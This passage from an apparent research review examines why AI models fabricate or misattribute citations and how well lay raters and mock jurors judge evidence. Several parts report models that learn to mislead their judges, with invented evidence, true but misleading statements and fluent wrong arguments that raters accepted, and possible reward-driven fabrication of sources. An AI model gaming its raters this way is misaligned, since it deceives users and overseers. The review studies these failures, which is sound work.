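The shopping experiment is the cleanest of these comparisons, because the main difference between the two assistants was what the customer knew when giving the rating. In the repaired reading experiment, the agent gained access to the story when its judge did, so better judging may not explain all of the 23 points. The penalty in the Old Bailey study required a complete list of the true evidence, which nobody has for an open question about the world.

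A judge also needs enough time to use the information. The freelancers who rated the reading task had the entire passage but only three minutes, and after the model was trained, they accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers. The model had given them a fluent argument and sometimes a well-chosen fragment of the text. However, their verdicts were used only to test the model. A model trained on the verdicts of people with access to the passage might have learned to avoid the claims they could most easily refute.

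None of these experiments reproduces the situation of GopherCite's lay raters, who saw a genuine quotation but not the rest of its page. The Old Bailey prosecutors invented evidence, which GopherCite had little opportunity to do. The closest parallels are the real fragments that misled readers of the QuALITY passages and the shopping assistant's true but misleading statements.

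## Made-up citations before and after post-training

The Old Bailey prosecutors learned to invent evidence because they were rewarded for it. Assistants in everyday use also cite court cases, papers and web pages that don't exist, but they may do so for the simpler reason that they know no suitable source and produce text that looks like one. The remedy depends on the cause, because better search tools would supply missing knowledge but would not remove a habit that training rewards.

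If models fabricate citations because they lack knowledge, they should do it most when the source is obscure, do it even before post-training, and mostly stop once they can search. If they do it because training rewards looking well sourced, fabrication should rise during post-training, especially where an honest model would admit that it has no source. Asking for citations should also increase fabrication. The same model could fabricate for both reasons.

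### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations to both pre-training and post-training. They first show that a base model (one without post-training) will make mistakes even if its training text contains none, because it can't infer facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In a simplified case, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The same probably applies to obscure references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models fabricate more references on subjects that get little coverage in their training text.

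Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give it no reason to. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model with any chance of being right should guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

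p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, tested four leading models that were told how their answers would be scored. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for mistakes rose, but not often enough. Under scoring equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

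This argument applies to tests that check the answer. A judge who rarely checks citations can reward a model even for citations that are certain to be false. Suppose the judge looks up one citation in ten, gives a point for each one that passes or goes unchecked, and deducts L points for each fake it catches. A fake then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × L points on average, so inventing citations raises the average score as long as the deduction is less than nine points.

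### Naboulsi's experiment

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for this incentive in models that anyone can download. The study was pre-registered, which means that Naboulsi published the predictions and the planned analysis before collecting any data. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine, and came in three equal groups:

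- **Well-known source.** A real and widely cited source exists.
- **Obscure source.** A real source exists, but few others cite it, so the model has probably not memorized it.
- **No source.** Naboulsi made up the subject and searched databases to confirm that nothing matched, so any citation offered as the source is a fabrication.

The twelve models came from three families, each tested at four stages: the base model, the model after imitation, the model after training on preferences, and the finished release. None had a search tool. Each model answered every question under four prompts: the question alone, a request for at least two citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and a request for a long answer with no mention of citations. Naboulsi checked the 40,840 citations against databases. An AI judge with web access then reviewed every citation that the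 databases did not confirm and, in a later correction, about three-quarters of the confirmed ones. An answer counted as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation, so an answer with no citations counted as clean.

On questions with an obscure source, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones. The prompt also made a large difference:

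| Models | Question alone | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

These are estimates from a statistical model, but the raw shares also fall from 15.8% to 2.5% for base models and rise from 39.5% to 68.9% for post-trained ones. Length does not explain the rise, although longer answers have more room for citations. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning citations, the estimate was only 45%.

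The absolute rates are uncertain. In a check of 150 citations, about a fifth of those the procedure labelled fabricated were real, and it missed about a fifth of the fabricated ones. Only Naboulsi labelled citations by hand. Still, errors of this size could not easily explain the large differences between base and post-trained models.

### What counts against the reward explanation

Naboulsi's main prediction failed. Fabrication rose about as steeply on questions with a well-known source as on questions with an obscure one, where Naboulsi expected the steepest rise because the incentive to invent a source should be greatest. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimate moved slightly away from the prediction. Rewarding every citation, whatever the subject, might still raise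 fabrication on all kinds of questions, but so might a general habit of citing, whatever its origin.

The timing also fits poorly with the reward explanation. The odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times the base model's after imitation training, 17 times after preference training and 17 times in the finished release. Most of the rise therefore came before preference training, which may have added to it but did not start it. A model that imitates answers full of references it has never seen may learn to supply references without learning which ones exist.

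The base models are also a poor standard of honesty, because they rarely cite anything. Only 5% of answers from the base version of OLMo 2, one of the three families, contained a citation, compared with 76% from the finished version. The base models' low rates partly reflect a failure to follow the prompt. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three added models, did cite heavily, and it behaved like a post-trained model. Its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when it was asked for citations.

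Instruction-following, which post-training teaches, could explain the effect of the prompt. If a model complies with a request for two citations but can produce only one real source, it will invent the other, even if it hasn't learned that fake citations earn approval. When the prompt said that uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32% across all twelve models, which fits this explanation.

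Lack of knowledge may not fully explain made-up citations either. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one small post-trained model as it wrote citations. On new questions, the classifier ranked a fabricated citation as more suspect than a real one 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's activity therefore contains information about which citations are fake, and different training might teach the model to use it. This doesn't show that the model knows it is inventing a source, and a classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations.

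### A judge that sees only the surface

Naboulsi also built a preference model that had no information about whether a citation was real. Its four features were the number of citations, their formatting, how plausible the authors' names looked, and how plausible the publications looked. Naboulsi trained it on two of the model families, then used it to compare base and finished answers from the third. It chose the finished model's answer 86% of the time.

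The number of citations accounts for almost all of this preference. Among pairs with equal numbers, it fell to 52%, and most of those pairs were ties. The result shows only that a judge who counts citations would favour the models that fabricate more, not that realistic-looking fakes fool a judge. Search Arena's visitors also favoured answers with more sources, so a reward model trained on such votes could behave similarly. Naboulsi did not test any developer's reward model.

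### Rates in deployed systems

Search tools have greatly reduced fabricated citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. More recent audits of assistants with search tools show that the larger problem is now often misattribution, where a citation names a real source that does not support the claim.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited web addresses had ever existed. It counted a dead link as fabricated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked whether biomedical research agents invented identifiers or cited real papers that did not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to compare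 claims in research reports with the pages cited for them.

| Systems | Fabricated | Misattributed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight search assistants (Rao and colleagues) | 4.8% of links | not measured |
| Two deep research agents (Rao and colleagues) | 10.7% of links | not measured |
| Biomedical agents (*OpenBioRQ*) | 0.7% of identifiers | 15.9% of real citations |
| Research agents on 11 commercial models (Onweller and colleagues) | not measured | 23% to 61% of cited claims |

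The figure for deep research agents mostly reflects Google's agent, which fabricated 13.3% of its links, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Deep Research invented no references in a test on physics and astronomy, and that 78% of its references were correct in every detail. For questions about healthcare and medicine, Rao and colleagues found that 5% to 17% of links were dead, depending on the model, but these include links to real pages that have since disappeared.

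Onweller and colleagues' range probably overestimates misattribution. Their judge failed claims when it was uncertain, as well as when the source lacked or contradicted them, and their software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. Their comparison of search depth is more informative, because the scoring stayed the same. When they raised the limit on an agent's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked. The agents had access to real sources, so a shortage of them can't explain the decline. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. That would be a reading failure and need not involve a reward.

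Failures in law are well documented, but no recent rate isolates either fault. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial legal research tools in spring 2024 and found that they gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. That range includes both false statements about the law and misattributed sources. In most of the paper's published examples, the tool misread a real authority. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court held. Models do far worse without search. In *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), 20 of 21 models gave wrong or largely wrong authorities more than 94% of the time when they had to recall cases from memory.

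Some of these errors reach the courts. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. A public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors by October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. These counts include only the cases that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

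### Changing only the reward

Comparing existing models can't establish the cause, because they differ in too many ways. Demir asked ten models which of several legal holdings a court had cited a case for, and removed the right holding from 1,670 items. Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these items, although they could answer "none". Jev, a model that its developer trained to give accurate probabilities instead of pleasing raters, did so in 30%. The reward may explain Jev's lower rate, but so may its different design. Jev also answered "none" more often in general, including on 26% of the items that did have a right answer, compared with under 8% for the others.

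A decisive experiment would train three copies of one imitation-trained model on the same questions, with the same prompts and the same limit on drift from the starting model. The first copy would earn a reward for every citation that looks genuine, the second only for citations that exist and support the claim, and the third for the answer alone, whatever it cites. None would have a search tool. Researchers would then give all three Naboulsi's questions. If rewarding the look of a source causes fabrication, the first copy should fabricate more than the third. If obedience or lack of knowledge is enough to explain fabrication, the two should fabricate at about the same rate, since they began with the same knowledge and the same training in following instructions. The second copy would show how much fabrication a better reward can remove. Researchers would also have to count its real citations,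 because it could avoid fakes by citing nothing.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) shows that such an experiment is practical. It varied the reward for "I don't know" on questions with checkable answers, and moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. For citations, researchers would also need to vary the imitation stage, where most of the rise in Naboulsi's study occurred. They could train one model on examples that always supply references and another on examples that decline when the base model does not know the source, then train both with the same reward.

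## What mock-jury experiments show about lay judgment of expert evidence

A reward model trained on lay ratings can learn to rate sound evidence higher only if the raters do so themselves. Courts rely on the same ability when lay jurors weigh expert testimony. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, calls this a paradox, because jurors need an expert to supply knowledge they lack but must then decide whether the expert's testimony is sound. Psychologists have run many experiments on how well jurors do this.

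### Building a right answer into a trial

In most real trials nobody knows for certain what the right verdict is, so researchers can't use them to measure how often jurors are misled. In a mock-jury experiment, volunteers acting as jurors read, hear or watch a short trial and give a verdict, sometimes after discussing the case as a group. Researchers write several versions of the trial that differ in one respect, such as how well the expert carried out a study, and assign volunteers to versions at random. If verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the trial caused the difference.

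Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, used this method with 192 students in 32 juries of six. The students listened to a trial in which a worker blamed his colon cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. The worker's expert described a study that linked PCBs to cancer in rats, and the company's expert described one that found no link. One study was strong. It had a control group (rats that received no PCBs), gave the other rats realistic doses and had passed peer review. The weak study lacked all three.

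Half the students heard the worker's expert present the strong study, and half heard the company's expert present it. A juror who always sided with injured workers would be right only half the time. The two experts had similar credentials and fees, and the actors who played them swapped roles between recordings, so jurors had to rely on the research to tell the experts apart.

Salerno and colleagues call a verdict scientifically accurate if it agrees with the strong study. Such a verdict can still be wrong about the world, because a badly run study can reach a true conclusion. The experiment measures whether lay people respond to the quality of evidence, which is the most anyone could ask of a rater who sees only that evidence.

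### Sensitivity and skepticism

A warning that makes jurors less likely to believe weak evidence may have improved their sensitivity (how well they tell good evidence from bad) or only raised their skepticism (a general reluctance to accept any evidence). To find out which, researchers have to test the warning on strong evidence as well.

The difference is easiest to see in research on eyewitnesses. In 2012 the New Jersey courts introduced a detailed jury instruction explaining that memory does not work like a video recording and that police can influence a witness's choice from a line-up. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 people a video of a murder trial that depended on one witness, who had picked the defendant from a set of photographs. In the version with strong identification evidence,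 the officer in charge did not know which photograph showed the suspect and told the witness that the culprit might not be among them. In the version with weak evidence, the officer knew, asked leading questions and confirmed the witness's choice.

Papailiou and colleagues also review two earlier experiments with the same design. Greene tested the *Telfaire* instruction, a shorter warning that American courts have used since the 1970s. Pawlenko and colleagues showed some of their 293 students 24 slides about what makes an identification reliable. The table shows how many mock jurors voted to convict.

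| What jurors received | Weak identification | Strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Papailiou and colleagues: standard instruction | 23% | 26% |
| Papailiou and colleagues: New Jersey instruction | 9% | 12% |
| Greene: no *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 41% |
| Greene: *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 7% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues: standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% |
| Pawlenko and colleagues: slides | 16% | 55% |

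The New Jersey instruction more than halved convictions, but the gap in conviction rates between strong and weak evidence stayed at three percentage points. Jurors became more skeptical without becoming more sensitive to the strength of the evidence. The *Telfaire* instruction did worse, nearly erasing a distinction that jurors made without it. Only the slides raised sensitivity, but Papailiou and colleagues doubt that courts would find them easy to use.

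Expert testimony on memory has mostly had the same effect as the instructions. According to a review cited in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, such testimony made jurors more skeptical in 10 of 12 studies before 1995. The reviewers could also check for sensitivity in eight of those studies, and it rose in only two.

### Flaws that jurors notice and miss

In 2009 McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez tested whether mock jurors notice three flaws in an expert's study: a missing control group, a confound (another difference between the groups being compared that could explain the result), and an experimenter who knew what result to expect and could have influenced it. Jurors gave lower ratings to the study without a control group but not to the studies with the other flaws. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) reports the same pattern among 223 people eligible for jury service.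 They read a child sexual abuse case in which the defence's expert described his own research on witness memory.

Accounts of this research disagree about whether jurors notice a missing control group. Margaret Kovera, who took part in much of the research, writes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that jurors failed to recognize any of the three flaws. But Chorn and Kovera write in a 2019 paper, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, that jurors do notice a missing control group, and the 2010 result supports this. They suggest that lay people are more familiar with control groups than with the other problems.

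Most people also understand that a study needs enough participants. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave 360 people short criminal cases in which a defence lawyer cited a study of false memory. Half of these people had doctorates, and everyone first read a glossary of research terms and had to answer questions about it correctly. When the study had about 1,000 participants instead of about 10, lay people's confidence in it rose from 53 to 68 on a 100-point scale in one experiment and from 54 to 65 in another.

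Other signs of quality made less difference. People with doctorates rated a replication about five points higher than a first study, and a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, about seven points higher. Lay people rated all three about the same, even though the glossary explained the terms. Neither group rated preregistered studies higher. This may be reasonable, since Wiechert and colleagues cite evidence that preregistered findings in psychology do not necessarily replicate more often.

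None of these features changed how guilty participants thought the defendant was. Their guilt ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, and those who found the research more reliable were not clearly more inclined to acquit. Every case included a study that favoured the defence, so the experiment can't show whether participants used the research at all when they judged guilt. It does show that people can recognize good evidence without letting its quality affect their decision.

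### Credentials, complexity and delivery

Jurors who can't evaluate an expert's research may go by what they know about the expert instead. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel tested this in 1996 by varying an expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. According to Salerno and colleagues, who adapted their PCB trial from that experiment, it and a later study found that when experts use complicated language, jurors miss more flaws in the science and rely more on cues such as the expert's credentials, fee and frequency of testifying.

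Martin and Moore (2018), in *Study of Juror Judgments*, describe three experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer on fingerprint and bite-mark evidence. Participants watched a dramatized criminal trial, then deliberated. In the first, the examiner's experience seemed to influence jurors more than whether scientists had validated the method. This is a poor way to judge evidence, because an examiner can spend decades using a method that doesn't work. But the examiner's experience did not seem to affect the verdicts.

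In another of Schweitzer's experiments, the expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors. This lowered the value jurors placed on bite marks but made fingerprint analysis seem more credible. Schweitzer suggests that jurors already trusted fingerprints more. If raters react the same way, an agent that admits uncertainty will get higher ratings on subjects where people already trust the evidence and lower ratings on others, whether or not the admission is justified.

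More recent work gives reason to doubt that credentials matter much. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,853 people read a murder case where an expert matched DNA from a car door handle to the defendant. Participants thought that an expert with a doctorate had more expertise than one with a bachelor's degree, but they were no more likely to convict. Their satisfaction with the expert's explanation predicted their verdicts better, with each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a guilty verdict by between 1.4 and 1.9.

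This is only a correlation, and jurors who already thought the defendant guilty may have been easier to satisfy. So in the third experiment, Gittings and colleagues varied only the delivery. Some of the 738 participants read clear, confident testimony, while others read the same findings in a hesitant, casual style with "like" scattered through it. The clear version made the expert seem more knowledgeable but had no measurable overall effect on verdicts, although participants who thought the expert more knowledgeable were more likely to convict. The difference in style was mild, and even the hesitant version scored 5.7 out of 7 for satisfaction, compared with 6.1 for the clear one.

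Gittings and colleagues did not vary the quality of the DNA evidence, so their results can't show whether satisfied jurors were right to be satisfied. The results do show that wording alone can change how expert someone seems. Post-training can easily change an AI agent's wording, while a witness in court can do much less about a lack of experience.

### Cross-examination, opposing experts and training

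The opposing side in a trial has two main ways to expose weak expert evidence. It can cross-examine the expert or call an expert of its own.

In 2008, Levett and Kovera tested the effect of opposing experts, using a written trial in which the quality of the defence expert's research varied. Some participants also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticized the methods of the defence's research. Participants convicted more often when there was an opposing expert, regardless of whether this expert discussed the methods or whether the original research was sound. Kovera explains in her overview for the Association for Psychological Science that the disagreement led jurors to doubt both experts. An opposing expert made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research only in a later study by Jones and Kovera, in which the expert used a visual demonstration to show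 jurors the flaws and explain why they undermined the conclusion.

Cross-examination has a mixed record too. According to the same overview, it helped jurors recognize a missing control group, but not a study that failed to measure what it was supposed to measure. Chorn and Kovera tested it with 192 mock jurors in a case about a child's intelligence test. In one version, the expert admitted under questioning that her expectations could have biased the result, because she had tested only children whom the school thought might need remedial classes. Even this admission did not make jurors better at judging the test. In another version, she called the test's reliability "average" instead of "excellent", which jurors could reasonably have considered good enough.

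In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, cross-examination worked best when jurors deliberated afterward. Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weak study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after they deliberated.

| Cross-examination of the weak expert | Strong expert: before → after | Weak expert: before → after |
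|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and past testimony only | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 |
| The same, plus the study's flaws | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 |

Jurors who did not hear the scientific questions at first found the weak expert slightly more credible than the strong one. Jurors who had heard the flaws rated the two experts almost equally before deliberation, but afterward they rated the strong expert about one and a half points higher. Because the strong expert gained credibility while the weak one lost it, these jurors had become more sensitive to the difference between the experts rather than more skeptical of both.

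The benefit to verdicts is less certain. Salerno and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that deliberation reliably helped only the jurors who had heard the scientific questions. Yet the average verdict moved towards the one supported by the strong study by about the same amount in both groups, 1.2 points on a 22-point scale. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the strong study supported. About a fifth ran out of time, so nearly as many must have agreed on the wrong verdict as on the right one. These totals are hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual verdicts, which on average clearly favoured the strong study.

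During deliberations, jurors spent 80% of their comments about the experts on the research itself and 14% on matters such as credentials and fees. Oddly, the juries that talked relatively more about credentials and fees were more likely to reach the right verdict. When the flaws had been pointed out, these comments seemed to help jurors who already favoured the strong study to convince the others. The link across juries was barely statistically significant, but if it is real, it supports the point that superficial arguments can lead people to the right answer when the person making them happens to be right.

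Training jurors before the trial can also improve their sensitivity to the quality of testimony. FIU News' *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* describes a four-and-a-half-minute video that explains how examiners compare fingerprints, shoe prints and tyre marks, and what they can properly say in court. *Improving juror assessments of forensic testimony and its effects on decision-making* (2023) reports a test of this video on 641 people. Those who had not seen it rated the expert about the same whether the testimony was low or high quality. Those who had seen it rated the low-quality expert and testimony lower by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, a moderate difference. Special instructions after the trial had no effect.

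The video did not change the verdicts or the jurors' ratings of the print evidence. Jurors who had learned to criticize the testimony apparently gave the print as much weight as before. In a companion experiment, *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors*, the video also lowered ratings of improper testimony. But participants rated only improper statements, so their lower ratings could equally reflect general skepticism.

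### Shortcuts or competence?

Jurors in these experiments may be using shortcuts. On this view, people think hard about an argument only when they are able and willing to, and otherwise judge by signs such as an expert's title, experience or confident manner. The findings on complex language fit this view, as does jurors' failure to notice confounds and biased testing.

People may also judge research by whether they like its conclusion. Hans describes an early experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. In a study of attitudes to climate change, people with more scientific knowledge were more biased in how they interpreted the evidence.

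The other reading is that jurors are competent, particularly when someone explains the evidence well. The best experimental support for this comes from *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007). The participants were 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware. They were divided into 60 juries of eight and watched a filmed robbery trial adapted from a real case. The main evidence was a match between the defendant's mitochondrial DNA and two hairs in a discarded sweatshirt. Mitochondrial DNA is inherited only from the mother, and many people share the same sequence, so it identifies a person less precisely than DNA from the cell nucleus.

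Before deliberation, 89% of jurors knew that nuclear DNA is better at proving identity. Hans and colleagues also set a trap by giving the defendant a half-brother who lived nearby and had the same father but a different mother. Neither the lawyers nor the experts explained whether the hairs could be the half-brother's. After deliberation, 90% of jurors correctly ruled him out as their source, which required them to apply what they had heard to a new question.

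Jurors also adjusted their trust to the evidence. Before the trial, 64% rated DNA evidence in general as extremely reliable. Afterwards, 35% rated the mitochondrial evidence as very or extremely reliable. Their average score on eight factual questions rose slightly during deliberation, from 5.6 to 5.8. Because every jury deliberated, some of this gain may come from answering the same questions twice. Jurors with more education scored higher, especially those who had taken more science and mathematics courses.

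Jurors had more trouble when the two sides disagreed. In a few people, mitochondrial DNA varies from cell to cell. The defence's expert explained that men whose DNA differed from that of the hairs at a single point therefore could not be excluded. This meant that more men could have left the hairs than the prosecution had estimated. The prosecutor replied, wrongly, that this was irrelevant because the defendant's own DNA showed no such variation. About two-thirds of jurors rejected the prosecutor's claim on the questionnaire. But the options were "true", "false" and "don't know", so some may have guessed, and the transcripts of the deliberations show several jurors repeating the mistake.

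Studies of real trials also support the view that juries are competent. Hans cites research in which trial judges recorded the verdict they would have given. The judges agreed with the jury in 78% of both criminal and civil cases, and the strength of the evidence was the best predictor of jury verdicts. This is better evidence that juries are competent in general than that they judge expert evidence well, because trial judges may have no more scientific training than jurors and can make the same errors. If judges and juries both usually convict, they will also agree fairly often by chance.

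The two readings draw on different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Hans and colleagues tested whether jurors could understand and apply facts that experts had explained to them, often with both sides in agreement. The experiments on confounds and biased testing asked jurors to find a flaw for themselves. Lay people are fairly good at applying explained facts but poor at finding flaws, and they sometimes still miss a flaw with help from a lawyer or a second expert. For GopherCite's raters, checking an answer against its quotation was like applying explained facts, and spotting a misleading source was like finding a flaw.

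### From jurors to raters

Many participants in these experiments were more like AI raters than real jurors. Papailiou and colleagues paid people $2 to watch a trial at home. Gittings and colleagues also recruited online, as did Wiechert and colleagues. These participants decided alone, and their decisions had no consequences. Wiechert and colleagues treat this as a limit on what their study can show about courts, but it makes the results more applicable to raters.

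The experiments with cross-examination and deliberation apply less directly, because raters usually have neither. GopherCite's raters worked alone, and nobody questioned the quotations they were shown. Researchers tested the system by majority vote, but voting does not let raters point out flaws to each other. The better results of juries that heard the flaws and then discussed them are therefore a poor guide to the results of ordinary rating.

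Raters compare two answers side by side, but this may not help them notice flaws. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, mock jurors heard about a study with a control group and a study without one in the same trial. Until someone pointed out the flaws, they found the expert with the weaker study at least as credible.

Skepticism is also nearly useless for training when raters compare two answers side by side. If a warning makes raters think less of both answers by the same amount, their preference stays the same, and so does what the reward model learns. When raters judge each answer separately, as with GopherCite's "supported" label, more skeptical raters pass fewer answers, including good ones. The warning to GopherCite's raters about deliberate lies would therefore improve training only if it made them more sensitive to the quality of the evidence, which the courtroom warnings in these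 experiments mostly did not do.

Even if raters become more sensitive to the quality of evidence, the reward may not reflect it. The forensic video changed jurors' opinion of the expert but not their verdicts, and larger samples raised people's confidence in research without changing their judgments of guilt. WebGPT's reward model learned only from raters' overall preferences. If raters behave like these mock jurors, they could correctly mark a source as weak and still prefer the answer that cites it.

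The largest difference from AI training is that experts in a mock trial give fixed testimony and do not learn from the verdicts. Lawyers in real cases get slow feedback from verdicts, since they can hire experts who have convinced earlier juries. Gittings and colleagues advise them to choose experts who communicate well. An AI model in training receives the same kind of feedback over many thousands of answers, and it can change what it says as well as how it says it.

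Small biases matter more in AI training than in a mock trial. In Gittings and colleagues' third experiment, clearer delivery had no detectable overall effect on the verdicts of 738 people. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons could still pick up a preference too small for that experiment to detect, and an agent could then satisfy it in every answer.

Optimization can also reduce the benefit of training the raters. The forensic video teaches people which statements an examiner should not make, such as claims the method can't support. An agent rewarded by raters who had seen the video could learn to avoid those statements without strengthening its evidence. The mock-jury experiments can't rule this out, because they measure sensitivity to testimony that nobody has optimized. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, where the model did learn from a reward, raters became much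 worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

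## What courts require of expert evidence before a jury hears it

Mock jurors often miss flaws in an expert's research, and American courts do not rely on real jurors to catch them all. If one side objects to an expert, the trial judge decides whether the testimony is reliable enough for the jury to hear, which lawyers call gatekeeping.

Courts have particular reasons to screen experts. Ordinary witnesses mostly report what they saw or heard, which jurors can judge from their own experience, but experts can give opinions on matters that jurors know little about. Each side also chooses and pays its own experts, so it can keep looking until it finds one who agrees with it.

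Hans and Saks (2018) point out in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that this arrangement has a weakness because trial judges usually know less about the subject than the experts they screen. They quote a federal appeals judge who admitted in 1995 that he and his colleagues were "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". Judges can also wrongly exclude evidence that would have helped the jury, and a party that loses its only expert often loses the case without a trial.

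### From general acceptance to reliability

The oldest American test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 murder case. James Frye wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed a lie-detector test based on changes in blood pressure. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to allow the testimony because a method had to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

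This test is fairly easy to apply, since the trial judge only has to find out what specialists think of the method. But it keeps out sound methods that are too new to be generally accepted, and the result depends on who counts as a specialist. For example, bite-mark comparison passes if the specialists are the people who do it for a living. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use the *Frye* test.

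Federal courts abandoned it in 1993 after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of some 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and laboratory studies, comparisons with the chemical structure of other drugs, and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye*, and that trial judges had to assess reliability for themselves. It suggested several questions:

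- Can anyone test the theory, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed and published the work?
- How often does the technique give a wrong answer, and are there standards for using it?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

The Court did not intend these as a checklist. It also left much to the jury, calling cross-examination and contrary evidence the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that some trial judges would not either. The appeals court excluded the families' experts again when the case returned to it, in the 1995 opinion where the judge admitted to being no match for the witnesses.

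*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) dealt with experts who cite real research that doesn't support their conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician and smoker who had worked with fluid containing PCBs, developed lung cancer. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. The mice had a different kind of cancer, and Joiner was an adult with far less exposure. The Supreme Court held that a trial judge may exclude an opinion when there is "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so two trial judges can reach opposite decisions about similar testimony and both rulings can stand.

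In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended gatekeeping to all expert testimony, including opinions based on experience rather than science. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. An expert who examined the tyre by sight and touch concluded that it was defective. He reasoned that a tyre ruined by misuse should show at least two of four signs, and this one did not. The Court found no indication that other experts in the industry used this two-sign rule. It required experts to apply "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their ordinary work, and let trial judges choose which of the *Daubert* questions fit the expertise offered.

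### Rule 702 applied to one opinion

Rule 702 now includes much of what these decisions require. The witness must be qualified, and the testimony must meet four conditions. Since December 2023 the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show the court that each condition is more likely than not met.

The standard already existed, but Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts and litigants had treated these conditions as questions about how much weight the jury should give the evidence. For example, a trial judge who doubted that an expert had enough data might have let the jury decide. Under the rule, a judge who is not persuaded that the expert had enough data must exclude the opinion, even if a reasonable jury could have accepted it.

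The PCB trial in Salerno and colleagues' mock-jury experiment shows how the four conditions work. Suppose a toxicologist wants to testify that exposure to PCBs at work caused a man's colon cancer, and cites a study of rats.

| Clause of Rule 702 | What the party must show | A defect the clause would catch |
|---|---|---|
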